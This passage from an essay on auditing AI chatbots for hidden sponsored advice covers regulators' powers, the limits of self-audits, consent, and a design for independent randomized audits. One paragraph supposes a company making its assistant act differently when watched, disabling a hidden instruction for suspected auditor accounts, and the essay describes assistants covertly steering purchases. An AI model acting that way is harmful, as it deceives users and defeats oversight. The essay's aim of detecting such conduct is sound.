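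The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed choice. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Persuading someone to pay $50 more for a decent mattress probably wouldn't qualify, while steering people in financial trouble toward payday loans might. The ban depends partly on what people would otherwise have decided, but the phrase "reasonably likely" lets authorities act without running an experiment.

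The US Federal Trade Commission can act against ads that people don't recognize as ads. It can also order companies to file special reports even when it suspects no violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, asking how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. A similar order about shopping advice could uncover a hidden instruction or a paid ranking. Such evidence may be enough for a case about undisclosed advertising, since the commission doesn't have to prove how many people bought something because of the advertising.

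Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has the clearest power to order an experiment. Under a 2024 law, it can require a firm that it has designated, or is considering designating, to perform a specified test and to change how it treats some of its users during the test. The authority has this power in its competition work but not in ordinary consumer cases. In October 2025 it designated Google's search business, including AI answers within search but not the separate Gemini assistant. It did not designate OpenAI that year.

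### Can an audit be trusted?

Salvi, who led the book experiment, told Swissinfo that users have little basis for trusting a chatbot unless outside auditors can inspect the model (*How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*). A company that audits itself can choose a weak neutral version, a small sample or a convenient outcome, and decline to publish a bad result.

Bringing in academics solves only part of the problem. In the 2020 election study of Facebook and Instagram, Meta ran the experiments, while outside academics had the final say over the content of the papers. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023, because Meta employees knew things about the data and systems that the academics didn't know to ask about.

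A company could also make its product behave better during an audit. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them, and an AI company could likewise turn off a hidden instruction for accounts it suspects of belonging to auditors. The best protection is to draw the audit's sample from ordinary users and choose the dates without notice. Auditors can also compare the company's records with answers that volunteers saved independently. If a share f of the records is false and the auditors check k of them at random, then

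chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>.

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the company can't tell who the volunteers are, so volunteers should use ChatGPT normally and export their conversation histories afterward, instead of installing an extension that the company might detect.

Consent is difficult because people who know that a study is about sponsored advice will look out for it. In 2012 Facebook changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' feeds without asking for their consent to the experiment specifically, and the study caused an outcry when it was published two years later. Researchers can instead ask people to agree that the answers they receive may vary, then explain the purpose at the end and let them withdraw their data. However, people who agree may differ from those who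 refuse.

The ethical problem is smaller if the experiment removes commercial influence instead of adding it. If a company already gives everyone the commercial version, moving a random tenth of users to a neutral version exposes nobody to extra persuasion. Creating a more persuasive assistant just to measure its power requires explicit consent and a limit on what people can lose. Such an experiment should exclude loans and medical products.

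Companies will also object that an audit would reveal trade secrets. Most of the analysis doesn't need any, because the auditors can use data on which group each user was in, whether the two drafts differed, and whether the user bought the product. But someone outside the company has to read the hidden instructions and check how the company trained the model to confirm that the neutral version is neutral. A few inspectors could do this on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask to change a data request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

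### A workable division of labor

Only the company can run the assistant, so it should do that, but outsiders should make every decision that could change the result. Before the study, academics would publish a plan that defines the neutral version, the sponsored products, the flagged users and the main outcome. The plan would also state the smallest effect worth worrying about, the sample size needed to rule it out, and the date the results will be published.

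An outsider can assign users to groups without learning their names. The company replaces each account with a code and submits the full list. After a later public lottery draw, a statistician uses a fixed formula to combine the drawn number with each code, which determines the user's group. Because nobody knew the number when the company made the list, nobody could have steered particular users into one group. Anyone with the list and the number can repeat the calculation.

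During the study, the company would store both drafts of each relevant answer and send the auditors a daily fingerprint of the log, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if anyone later edits even one character. The fingerprint can't prevent the company from writing false entries, so the auditors would still need the volunteers' saved conversations.

A measurement firm or payment company would match the account codes to purchases. It would know the groups only as A and B, so it couldn't favor either one. The academics would survey a random sample of each group and run the published analysis plan. The audited company could ask them to remove confidential details from the report, but not to change an estimate or delay publication. It could pay for the work through a fund it doesn't control, so that the auditors' next contract doesn't depend on pleasing it.

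Regulators would support the audit by preserving the sealed logs and demanding records if the auditors found a mismatch. Unless a regulator can order a test, the company would have to agree to take part, and it could withdraw if early results looked bad. The auditors should therefore receive the data during the study, under a contract that lets them publish what they have if the company withdraws.
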